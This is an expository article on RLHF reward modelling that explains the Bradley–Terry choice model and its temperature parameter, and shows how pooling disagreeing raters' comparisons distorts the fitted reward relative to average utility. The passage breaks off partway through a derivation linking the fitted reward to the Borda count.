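# Nonlinear pairwise preference models and the distortion of aggregated rewards

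## Pairwise comparisons, scalar rewards and average utility

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model that continues text well may still answer requests poorly, so developers train it further on human judgements of its answers. Usually a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a function that gives each response a single number, called the reward. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

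People who compare responses have different preferences, so a reward fitted to their pooled choices may not favour the responses that serve them best on average. Whether it does depends largely on the curve that relates how much better a person finds a response to how often they pick it. In the standard model this curve is S-shaped, so averaging people's choices gives a different result than it would if the curve were a straight line.

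### Why raters compare answers instead of scoring them

Modern reward learning from comparisons dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both formats using simulated raters with access to the true reward. Fitting to comparisons worked much better than fitting to scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models. Their raters also could not make fine distinctions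 consistently when asked for an absolute number, and in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

One problem with scores is that raters do not share a scale. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. A judgment that one item is better than another leaves little to interpret. In search engine research, assessors also agree with one another more when they compare documents than when they grade them, according to *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025).

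Comparisons also have weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, lists biases towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position, as well as cyclic preferences. Absolute scores, however, tend to miss subtle differences. Another weakness of comparisons matters more for average utility. Goldberger and Rudi point out that ratings contain information about the average level of the items, while comparisons contain none. A rater who finds both answers excellent may well make the same choice as a rater who finds both poor.

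### The Bradley–Terry model

To convert choices into numbers, developers need a model of how people choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a closely related model in 1927. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits the Bradley–Terry model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

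Give each response x a positive strength s(x). The probability that a person prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)),

so the odds in favour of x are simply s(x) to s(y). Strengths multiply, which makes them awkward to work with, and most authors take logarithms. Let u(x) be the person's utility for x, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the response is to that person, and set s(x) = exp(β·u(x)). The same model now reads

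P(x over y) = σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function, which gives the curve its S-shape. Statisticians use the term link function for any curve that turns a difference in utility into a choice probability. β is the temperature parameter, and a higher β means more consistent choices.

Suppose a rater has utility 0.8 for one answer and 0.5 for another, and β is 5. The difference in utility times β is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so the rater picks the better answer about 82 times in 100. The odds form gives the same result, since the strengths are e^4 ≈ 54.6 and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, and 54.6 / (54.6 + 12.2) ≈ 0.82.

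The formula can look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple story about noisy judgement, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) set out in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. At the moment of choice the rater does not consult a fixed utility. The rater forms an impression of each response, equal to β·u plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. Let the errors be independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, whose probability of falling below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The impression of x then falls below t with probability exp(−s(x)·e^(−t)). To find how often x wins, take each possible impression t of x, multiply its density by the probability that the impression of y falls below t, and add up:

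P(x over y) = ∫ s(x)·e^(−t) · exp(−(s(x) + s(y))·e^(−t)) dt.

Substituting v = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of s(x)·exp(−(s(x) + s(y))·v) over positive v, which equals s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)).

Thurstone's model is the same except that its errors are normally distributed, so it uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. Both curves flatten at the ends. In psychological terms, the error in an impression tends towards a normal distribution if the impression is the average of many small stimuli and, for many common kinds of stimulus, towards a Gumbel distribution if it is the strongest of them. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to real data, so the choice between them makes little difference.

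In either version, only differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities, so adding 3 to every score changes none of them. For language models, the amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt, because raters compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards predict the same choices. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention. The unit is also arbitrary, because choices depend on β and utility only through their product. Even with a single, perfectly typical rater, the fitted reward therefore estimates β·u plus an unknown constant, not u itself.

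### From comparisons to a trained model

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) credits the standard three-stage form of the training procedure to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

The contractors first wrote model answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The result serves as the reference policy. (A policy here is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

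Next came the reward. For about 33,000 further prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses each, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, and fitted it by maximum likelihood: they looked for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice that means minimising the average of

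−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A comparison adds 0.20 to the total loss if the reward model scores the chosen response 1.5 higher than the rejected one, and 1.70 if it scores it 1.5 lower. When raters pick x over y in 70% of many trials, and the reward model is flexible enough, the total loss is lowest where σ(r(x) − r(y)) equals 0.7, which is a reward gap of about 0.85. The function r takes a prompt and a response as its inputs, but not the identity of the rater.

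The last stage trains the policy, starting from the reference policy, to maximise

average reward − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient λ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. (Many papers, including the one on DPO below, write β for this coefficient, which is unrelated to the β of the choice model.) Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty for several purposes, including keeping the output varied and keeping the policy within the range of text where the fitted reward is still valid. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the total is one. With λ at 0.5, a reward gap of 1.5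 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^3, or about 20.

In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues solve that formula for the reward, which becomes λ·log(new probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. They can then fit the policy directly to the choices, without a separate reward model, and reach the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

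The procedure worked well enough to become standard. OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model mostly with the preferences of their labellers and researchers.

### Two readings of a 60% win rate

Suppose a population chooses response X over response Y 60% of the time. One explanation is that everyone has the same taste but judges with some error. In that case, with β at 5, X is better than Y by 0.08 for everyone. The other explanation is that people disagree, and then the win rate doesn't determine which response is better on average. The following population also produces a 60% win rate.

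| Group | Share | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of choosing X (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 0.35 | 0 | 85% |
| Minority | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.245 (average) | 0.30 (average) | 60% |

Here Y has the higher average utility and X has the higher win rate. The minority's preference is almost three times as strong as the majority's (a utility gap of 1 against 0.35), but its choices are only modestly more lopsided. The majority chooses X 35 points more often than an even 50%, and the minority chooses Y 49 points more often. The curve flattens at large utility gaps, so the minority's extra intensity has little effect on its choices. A single reward fitted to the pooled choices puts X ahead by about 0.41, the same as for the population with one shared taste. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*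 that, unless the link function is a straight line, populations with different average utilities can produce identical win rates. In their starkest case, one population is indifferent between two responses and another splits evenly into opposed camps, and both produce a 50% win rate.

RLHF practitioners usually adopt the shared-taste reading without arguing for it. Christiano and colleagues even built a fixed error rate into their model, assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The shared-taste reading is sensible for some tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, which better procedures can remove, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, which it recommends recording and analysing.

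Slips and sincere differences can produce the same agreement rate, so the rate alone does not show which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16 on each pair if every pair were equally contested and raters chose independently. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where random guessing would give 25%. They attributed this to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially among similar texts, and saw such disagreement even between people who understood the task in much the same way. This is some evidence that the disagreement is noise, at least on narrow tasks such as summarising a post or continuing a story in a cheerful tone, but it is little guide to prompts on which people's values conflict.

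### Average utility and distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user, the imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. They use average utility as the benchmark for measuring how badly real users can fare when a developer optimises for that person. The average utility of a response is the mean of u(x) over the population, and that of a policy is the mean of this value over the responses it produces.

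In the example above, a developer who follows the fitted reward with no KL penalty gets a policy that always answers X. Its average utility is 0.245, and the best achievable is 0.30, so the ratio of best to achieved is 0.30 / 0.245, or 1.22. The distortion of a training method is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations, for a given β, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy. Because the definition assumes unlimited data, adding more raters would not remove a distortion above 1. Where the policy has to stay close to a reference policy, Gölz and colleagues compare it with the best policy within the same KL limit, so that distortion excludes any loss caused by the limit itself. They borrow the idea from voting theory, where distortion measures how much a voting rule loses by using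 only the order of people's preferences and not their strength.

A ratio of average utilities depends on where zero is set, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 0.3 to the majority's utilities for both responses in the table leaves every choice probability unchanged, but the averages become 0.455 and 0.51, and their ratio falls to 1.12. No number of comparisons could distinguish the original population from the one with raised utilities. This is one reason to define distortion by the worst case and to fix the range of utilities at 0 to 1 beforehand.

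Average utility is a debatable standard. It requires assuming that 0.35 for one person is worth the same as 0.35 for another, and it ignores how the total is distributed. Halpern and colleagues, on a wider scale, compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worse-off half would choose the first. Gölz and colleagues defend average utility only as a minimal requirement.

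## What the temperature parameter does and how to estimate it

A person who compares the same two responses many times will sometimes pick the one they like less. In the Bradley–Terry model, β determines how often that happens for a given difference in utility, d = u(x) − u(y). The chance of choosing x is P = σ(β·d), and the slope of this curve is β·P·(1 − P). At d = 0 the chance is one half, so the slope is β/4. Close to that point, an extra 0.01 of utility for x raises the chance of choosing it by a quarter of a percentage point if β is 1 and by 2.5 points if β is 10. The slope approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1.

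Utilities run from 0 to 1, so d cannot exceed 1, and β determines how much of the flat part of the curve lies within that range.

| β | Chance of choosing x at d = 0.25 | At d = 0.5 | At d = 1 | Slope at zero ÷ average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 76.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 2.35 |
| 10 | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.995% | 5.00 |

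The last column measures how far the curve departs from a straight line, which would have a ratio of 1. With the average slope taken between d = 0 and d = 1, the ratio is (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). Gölz and colleagues use this ratio to bound the average utility that a training method can lose.

At β = 1, the probability of choosing the preferred response rises almost linearly with the utility gap. Doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 raises that response's lead over an even split from 12 points to 23, so someone who cares twice as much shows it in their choices. At β = 10, the same doubling raises the lead only from 49.3 points to 49.995. A person with a gap of 0.5 picks the worse response about once in 150 comparisons, and a person with a gap of 1 about once in 22,000, so an observer would need hundreds of repetitions to tell them apart. With a low β, however, each answer carries little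 information. At β = 1, a person picks the worst possible response over the best more than a quarter of the time.

### Why choices alone do not determine β

A rater with β = 5 and utilities between 0 and 1 makes the same choices as a rater with β = 1 and utilities between 0 and 5. Fang and colleagues list two of the usual statistical conventions, making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero, but both fix only the zero point, so they don't determine which description is right. Their formula for reward models omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is a choice of units, so it doesn't make predictions of raters' choices less accurate, and developers don't have to estimate a number that their data cannot determine.

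With β set to 1, the fitted reward is in units of log-odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The size of a reward gap then depends on how consistent the raters were as well as on how much better one response is. A utility gap of 0.3 produces a reward gap of 0.6 if the rater's true β is 2, and 3.0 if it is 10. Someone who read those rewards as benefits would think the same improvement was five times as valuable in the second case. The fitted gaps do give a lower bound on β, however. If one person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, a reward gap of 4 for that person requires a β of at least 4.

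Many developers also rescale the reward after fitting it. Ziegler and colleagues gave it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's answers. For a single rater this removes β, because the standard deviation of β·u is proportional to β. If the utilities of those answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap of 0.3 becomes 1.5 whether β was 2 or 10. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same gap becomes 6. The rescaled gap therefore depends on how varied the reference policy's answers are, and it no longer predicts a choice probability.

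The reward's scale matters again when the policy is trained. For a single rater, the factor exp(r/λ) in the formula for the best policy is proportional to exp(β·u/λ), so doubling β has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient λ. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that this dependence on scale disappears if the developer fixes the total divergence from the reference policy instead of the penalty's weight.

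Several other quantities share the name or the symbol.

| Quantity | What it applies to | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| β in the choice model | People's choices between responses | More consistent choices |
| KL coefficient (λ here, β in DPO papers) | Training the policy | A policy closer to the reference policy |
| Sampling temperature | Generating text from a trained model | More random text |
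| Elo constant, ln 10 / 400 | Rating scales for chess players and chatbots | None, since it is a fixed convention |

The sampling temperature divides the model's scores for each possible next word before they become probabilities, so it works in the opposite direction to β. Aiyer and Shao (2026) therefore call β the inverse temperature in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, while Gölz and colleagues call it the temperature. The Elo constant converts rating points into log-odds, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A utility gap of 0.3 at β = 5 and a gap of 0.15 at β = 10 would both appear as a lead of about 261 Elo points.

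### Estimating β from repeated judgments

If one person chooses x over y with probability p, their utility gap is (1/β)·log(p/(1 − p)). Aiyer and Shao use this formula and assume β is known. The formula can also be solved for β if the gap is known, but the analyst has to define the gap to know it in advance. For example, the analyst can assign utility 1 to a person's favourite response and 0 to their least favourite. If the person then picks the favourite over the least favourite in 95 of 100 repetitions, the estimated β is log(95/5), or about 2.9.

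The estimate of β depends on which responses define the ends of the range from 0 to 1. If the worst response is gibberish, the range spans a larger difference in quality, and β comes out higher than if the worst response is a dull answer from a good model. An estimate of β therefore means little without a description of the range.

Comparing the worst and best responses directly also works badly when β is high, because the estimate is infinite if a person picks the best response 100 times out of 100. Adding intermediate responses helps. If there are two intermediate responses, and the person picks the better response 80% of the time at each of the three steps from worst to best, each step contributes log-odds of 1.39. β is then about 4.2, and the model implies that the person would pick the best over the worst 98.5% of the time. This shortcut assumes that the curve is logistic.

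All the repetitions must come from the same person, because disagreement between people pulls win rates towards one half just as carelessness does, and so makes people look less consistent than they are. Suppose everyone in a population has β = 10. For 60% of them X has utility 1 and Y has utility 0, and for the other 40% it is the reverse. Hardly anyone contradicts their own earlier choice, but the pooled win rate of X is 60%. An analyst who treated the pooled choices as one person's would estimate β at log(60/40), or about 0.4, which is a twenty-fifth of its true value.

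Asking the same person a question twice has its own difficulty, since people remember what they said. Researchers therefore leave a gap between sessions and hide the earlier answers. Aiyer and Shao assume that repeated answers are independent, but Gölz and colleagues allow for them to be perfectly correlated, in which case the second answer adds no information.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on their personal history. Ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, and they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the preferences they had first marked as "much better" and 59% of those marked as "slightly better". The difference is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but it could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

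The 68% gives a rough estimate of β. A person who chooses x with probability p, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so if all the pairs were equally hard, β times the utility gap d is about 1.4. β is then about 4.6 if the typical gap was 0.3, and about 14 if it was 0.1. The study did not measure the gap, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals.

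Even so, the figure suggests that slips account for a good deal of the disagreement in preference data. OpenAI's labellers, on a different task, agreed with one another more often (73% of the time) than these participants agreed with themselves. Consistency also seems to vary with the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, no rating moved by more than one point. This test is less strict than requiring the same choice, but the result is still some reason not to use a β estimated on one task for another.

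Some inconsistency in people's ratings is not the kind of noise that β describes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people score items on a 100-point scale. In one, an annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, annotators rated how harmful prompts were, and 17% of their paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

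Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no preference from people who respond to the wording. The Bradley–Terry model can represent having no preference between two options as a utility gap of zero, so someone who picks at random between two greetings need not have a low β. Wording effects are harder to model because they consistently shift choices in one direction. Treating them as random error would make the estimate of β too low and leave the bias in the scores.

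Few existing datasets allow any of these estimates. Ghafouri and colleagues chose theirs because people rarely judge the same output twice in the more widely used ones. Aiyer and Shao cite an early data release from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. It contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Some datasets record how strongly annotators prefer a response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test of whether such labels in one dataset, HelpSteer3, predict another annotator's choice. According to the paper, the test does not show that the scale fitted during training matches the true noise in the annotations. Agreement with another annotator also depends on shared taste, so it cannot isolate β.

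### When some people are more consistent than others

β probably varies from person to person, although we have so far treated it as the same for everyone. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices and reaction times, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold b in favour of one of them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 2b in place of β. A person who waits for more evidence before deciding therefore has a higher β, and raters presumably differ in how much evidence they wait for. Echenique and colleagues assume a common threshold, which they describe as equivalent to a common temperature.

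If β varies, choices reveal only each person's product of β and utility, and even unlimited repetition does not separate the two. Suppose Ana's choices between her best and worst responses have log-odds of 10, and Ben's have log-odds of 2. Asked about X and Y, Ana picks X 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) and Ben picks Y 77% of the time (log-odds of 1.2). An analyst could make sense of this in two ways:

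- Ana and Ben both have β = 10. Ana then prefers X by 0.2 and Ben prefers Y by 0.12, so X has the higher average utility. Ben's utilities span only a fifth of the range, which means that he cares less than Ana about which answer he gets.
- Their utilities both span the full range from 0 to 1. Ben then has β = 2 and prefers Y by 0.6, while Ana still prefers X by 0.2, so Y has the higher average utility. Ben cares as much as Ana does but chooses less carefully.

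We could not decide between these accounts by collecting more comparisons. The choice is partly a moral one about how much each person's preferences should count, and using a common β makes that choice implicitly.

Economists faced this problem long before language models existed. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure satisfies certain basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. As Echenique and colleagues recount, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that the theorem depends on treating utilities as rankings that cannot be compared between people. Allowing some comparison makes rules such as maximising average utility possible. Ranking responses by average utility only requires people's utilities to share a common unit. Adding a constant to all of Ben's utilities changes the averages of X and Y equally, so their order stays the same, but multiplying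 his utilities by five can reverse it. Assuming a common β provides that unit. Echenique and colleagues look for further evidence of preference intensity in how quickly people decide.

Statisticians have built models in which β varies from rater to rater, but mostly to answer a different question. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) give each rater u an accuracy γ_u, so that the probability of choosing x over y is F(γ_u·(s(x) − s(y))). F can be the logistic or the normal curve, and setting every γ_u to 1 recovers the ordinary model. They fit the scores and accuracies by gradient descent, alternating between the two. Doubling every accuracy and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale again needs a convention. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie,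 Li and colleagues (2026) suggest making the accuracies average 1. They also prove that when raters differ in reliability, modelling the differences gives more precise scores than ignoring them.

Each rater's accuracy can be estimated because the model assumes that the scores s(x) are the same for everyone. That assumption is reasonable when there is a right answer. Jin and colleagues test their method on ranking English texts by difficulty and countries by population. Xie and colleagues, whose examples include couriers judging the difficulty of delivery routes, say that they treat differences between raters as differences in expertise, not taste. If the same model were applied to preferences, it would treat dissent as error. A minority that consistently prefers Y in a population that mostly prefers X would get a negative accuracy, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a sign of an adversarial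 rater who is trying to reverse the ranking.

Giving more weight to consistent raters can also change the result. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators may have been better judges of harm or may have had stricter views, and a model with one shared set of scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

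### Other link functions

The logistic curve is one of many possible link functions. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) requires only that the curve never fall as the score difference rises, and that it be symmetric, so that the chances of x beating y and y beating x add up to 1. The normal curve of Thurstone's model satisfies both conditions and differs from the logistic mainly at large score differences. If the two curves have the same slope at zero, a normal chooser errs about once in 500 comparisons at the score difference where a logistic chooser errs once in 100. Strong preferences are therefore even harder to measure from choices under the normal curve. Yamasaki also describes a family of curves due to Hal Stern, with a parameter that moves the curve from pure guessing, through the logistic, to error-free choice.

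The aggregation problem would disappear if the probability of choosing a response were linear in the utility gap d. Suppose each person chooses x with probability 1/2 + c·d, with the same c for everyone and c no larger than 1/2, so that the probability stays between 0 and 1. The population's win rate is then 1/2 + c times the average utility gap, so the response with the higher average utility always wins more than half of its comparisons. One comparison per person is enough to find it, even if c is unknown. In the earlier example of a 70% majority and a 30% minority, X won 60% of comparisons despite its lower average utility. A linear model with c = 1/2 would give X only 47%.

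Developers cannot get this benefit by using a linear link function in their software. The link function describes how people choose, and if people choose along an S-shaped curve, their strong preferences are already compressed in the data. A straight line approximates that curve well only if β is low, around 1 or less, which would mean that people choose very erratically. Under a linear link, even with c at its maximum, someone who prefers x to y by half the full range of utility would still pick y a quarter of the time.

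Repeated choices by one person could in principle show which curve they follow. If someone picks x over y 65% of the time and y over z 65% of the time, the logistic model predicts that they will pick x over z 77.5% of the time, the normal model 78.0% and the straight line 80%. Telling the straight line from the logistic curve would take about a thousand repetitions of the x-versus-z choice, and the logistic and normal curves are even harder to tell apart. The straight line is easier to rule out when the gaps are wider, because with two steps of 80% it would predict a probability of 110%.

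Another approach is to estimate the curve along with the scores. Yamasaki's method starts from the logistic curve and fits the scores. It then sorts the pairs by score difference and replaces the curve with the non-decreasing one that best fits the observed win rates, averaging neighbours wherever they are out of order. It repeats these two steps, and the fit to the training data never gets worse. The method may settle on a solution that is not the best, and it can assign zero probability to an outcome that later happens. Yamasaki finds that it can improve predictions for football, baseball and tennis matches. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), a model that left the noise distribution, and therefore the curve, unspecified was less biased than the logistic model when the noise was not logistic, and usually more biased when it was.

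Kallus applies the idea to language models and trains a policy without assuming a particular link function. The unknown link function absorbs the scale of the reward, so β does not have to be estimated separately. If there are at least three possible responses and the comparisons are varied enough, the data still determine the reward up to its zero point and unit, which is enough to find the best policy for a given KL limit.

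These methods protect against choosing the wrong curve, but they still assume that one curve and one set of scores describe all the choices. In Kallus's model, individual valuations scatter randomly around a common reward in a way that does not depend on the responses, although real disagreement often does. If everyone is indifferent between two responses, the average utility gap is zero and the win rate is 50%. For another pair, X and Y, suppose 70% of people prefer X by 0.3 and 30% prefer Y by 0.7. The average gap is again zero, but at β = 5 the win rate of X is 58%, so no curve that turns average utility gaps into win rates can fit both pairs.

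## What one fitted reward measures when annotators disagree

When everyone has the same utilities, β changes the size of the fitted reward gaps but not which response ranks first. When people's utilities differ, β can also change the order. Suppose that for 18% of people, response a has utility 1 and response b has utility 0, while for the other 82%, a has utility 0 and b has utility 0.1. The average utility of a is then 0.18, more than twice b's average of 0.082.

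| β | Minority chooses a | Majority chooses a | Win rate of a | Fitted reward gap (a − b) | β × gap in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | 52.1% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.0% | 52.8% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 38.7% | 49.6% | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 26.9% | 40.1% | −0.40 | 0.98 |

The fitted gap is the log-odds of the win rate, and the last column shows what the gap would be if the reward measured average utility. People's utilities are the same in every row, but a comes first at β = 1 and b comes first at β = 10. The order reverses at a β of about 4.3.

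The minority can raise a's win rate by at most 9 points above an even split (18% of 50), and at β = 4.6 it raises it by 8.8. The majority's preference is only a tenth as strong, so it is still on the steep part of the curve. It lowers a's win rate by 2 points at β = 1, 9 points at β = 4.6 and 19 points at β = 10, so more careful raters would produce a worse reward in this population. As β grows without limit, the win rate tends to 18%, the share of people who prefer a, and the strength of their preference no longer matters.

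Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a hypothetical case of this kind in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them and very valuable to the poorer minority, but the fitted reward is higher for answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues call income hidden context because it affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They also point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving strong preferences more weight is not always an improvement.

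### Why pooling shrinks reward gaps

Pooling can distort the reward even when nobody's preferences conflict. Suppose half of a population prefers x to z with a gap of 4 in log-odds (β times the utility gap) and the other half is indifferent, so the average gap is 2. The first half chooses x 98.2% of the time and the second half 50%, so the pooled win rate is 74.1%. A reward fitted to that rate has a gap of 1.05, about half the true average.

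The logistic curve bends downwards for positive gaps, so the average of two points on it lies below the curve. If nobody prefers z and people's gaps differ, the fitted gap is therefore always smaller than the average gap. This can put responses in the wrong order. If a third response y beats z by 1.5 for everyone, its win rate against z is 82%, so comparisons with z would favour y over x even though x has the higher average gap. When people disagree about which response is better, the fitted gap can also be too large or have the wrong sign, as in the example with the 18% minority.

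Biostatisticians have long known about this shrinkage. In a 1988 article in *Biometrics*, Zeger, Liang and Albert distinguished subject-specific models, which allow for differences between individuals, from population-averaged models, which describe the aggregate response. One of their examples was the effect of mothers' smoking on children's respiratory disease. A subject-specific coefficient describes how the odds change for a given child, and a population-averaged coefficient describes how they change for children as a group. For logistic models, the second is generally closer to zero. *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* credits Zeger and colleagues with an approximate conversion, which for preference data reads

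fitted gap ≈ m / √(1 + 0.346·s²).

The formula assumes that people's gaps in log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

The formula shows that pooling penalises responses on which opinions vary. With β = 10, a response that is better than a baseline response by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has a fitted gap of about 0.78. A second response that is better than the same baseline by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a fitted gap of about 1.29. The second response therefore looks much better, although its average utility is lower.

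For a single rater, the fitted gap is proportional to β, which increases with the rater's consistency. In a population of raters who disagree, the fitted gap also levels off as β increases. If their utility gaps have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted gap is 0.10 at β = 1 and 0.49 at β = 10, and it never exceeds 0.57.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the error has no upper limit when gaps can be arbitrarily large. In one of their populations, everyone prefers b to a by 0.69 in log-odds and so chooses a one time in three. In another, half the people strongly prefer b and the other half prefer a by about 0.69. If the first half's gap is 6.9, the win rate of a is again exactly one third, but the average gap in favour of b is 3.1. Strengthening the first half's preference raises this average further, and a tiny adjustment to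 the other half keeps the win rate at one third. The two populations produce identical data, so no fitting method can be close to the average in both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility when each person's departure from the average is drawn independently from the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The 18% example violates the same-distribution assumption, because opinions on a vary ten times as much as opinions on b. Real disagreement probably violates it often, since some answers are more divisive than others.

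### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

The fitted reward reproduces the win rate exactly when there are only two responses, but with three or more, one score per response usually cannot reproduce every pairwise win rate. The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate, so it ranks responses the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count.

Let μ be the comparison distribution, the distribution from which developers draw both responses in each pair, independently of each other. Let p(x, y) be the population's win rate for x over y, and count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, so that p(x, x) = 1/2. The Borda score of x is its average win rate against a response drawn from μ:

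B(x) = Σ_y μ(y)·p(x, y).

Assume that the number of comparisons is unlimited, that the model can give each response any score, and that no win rate is exactly 0 or 1. The fit then minimises the average loss

L(r) = −Σ_x Σ_y μ(x)·μ(y)·p(x, y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

Consider a small increase in r(x), and look at one opponent y. In comparisons that x wins, the increase lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(r(x) − r(y)). In comparisons that x loses, it raises the loss at a rate of σ(r(x) − r(y)). Weighting the two by p(x, y) and 1 − p(x, y) gives a net rate of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y). Summing over opponents,

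∂L/∂r(x) = μ(x)·Σ_y μ(y)·[σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y)].

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every x, and therefore

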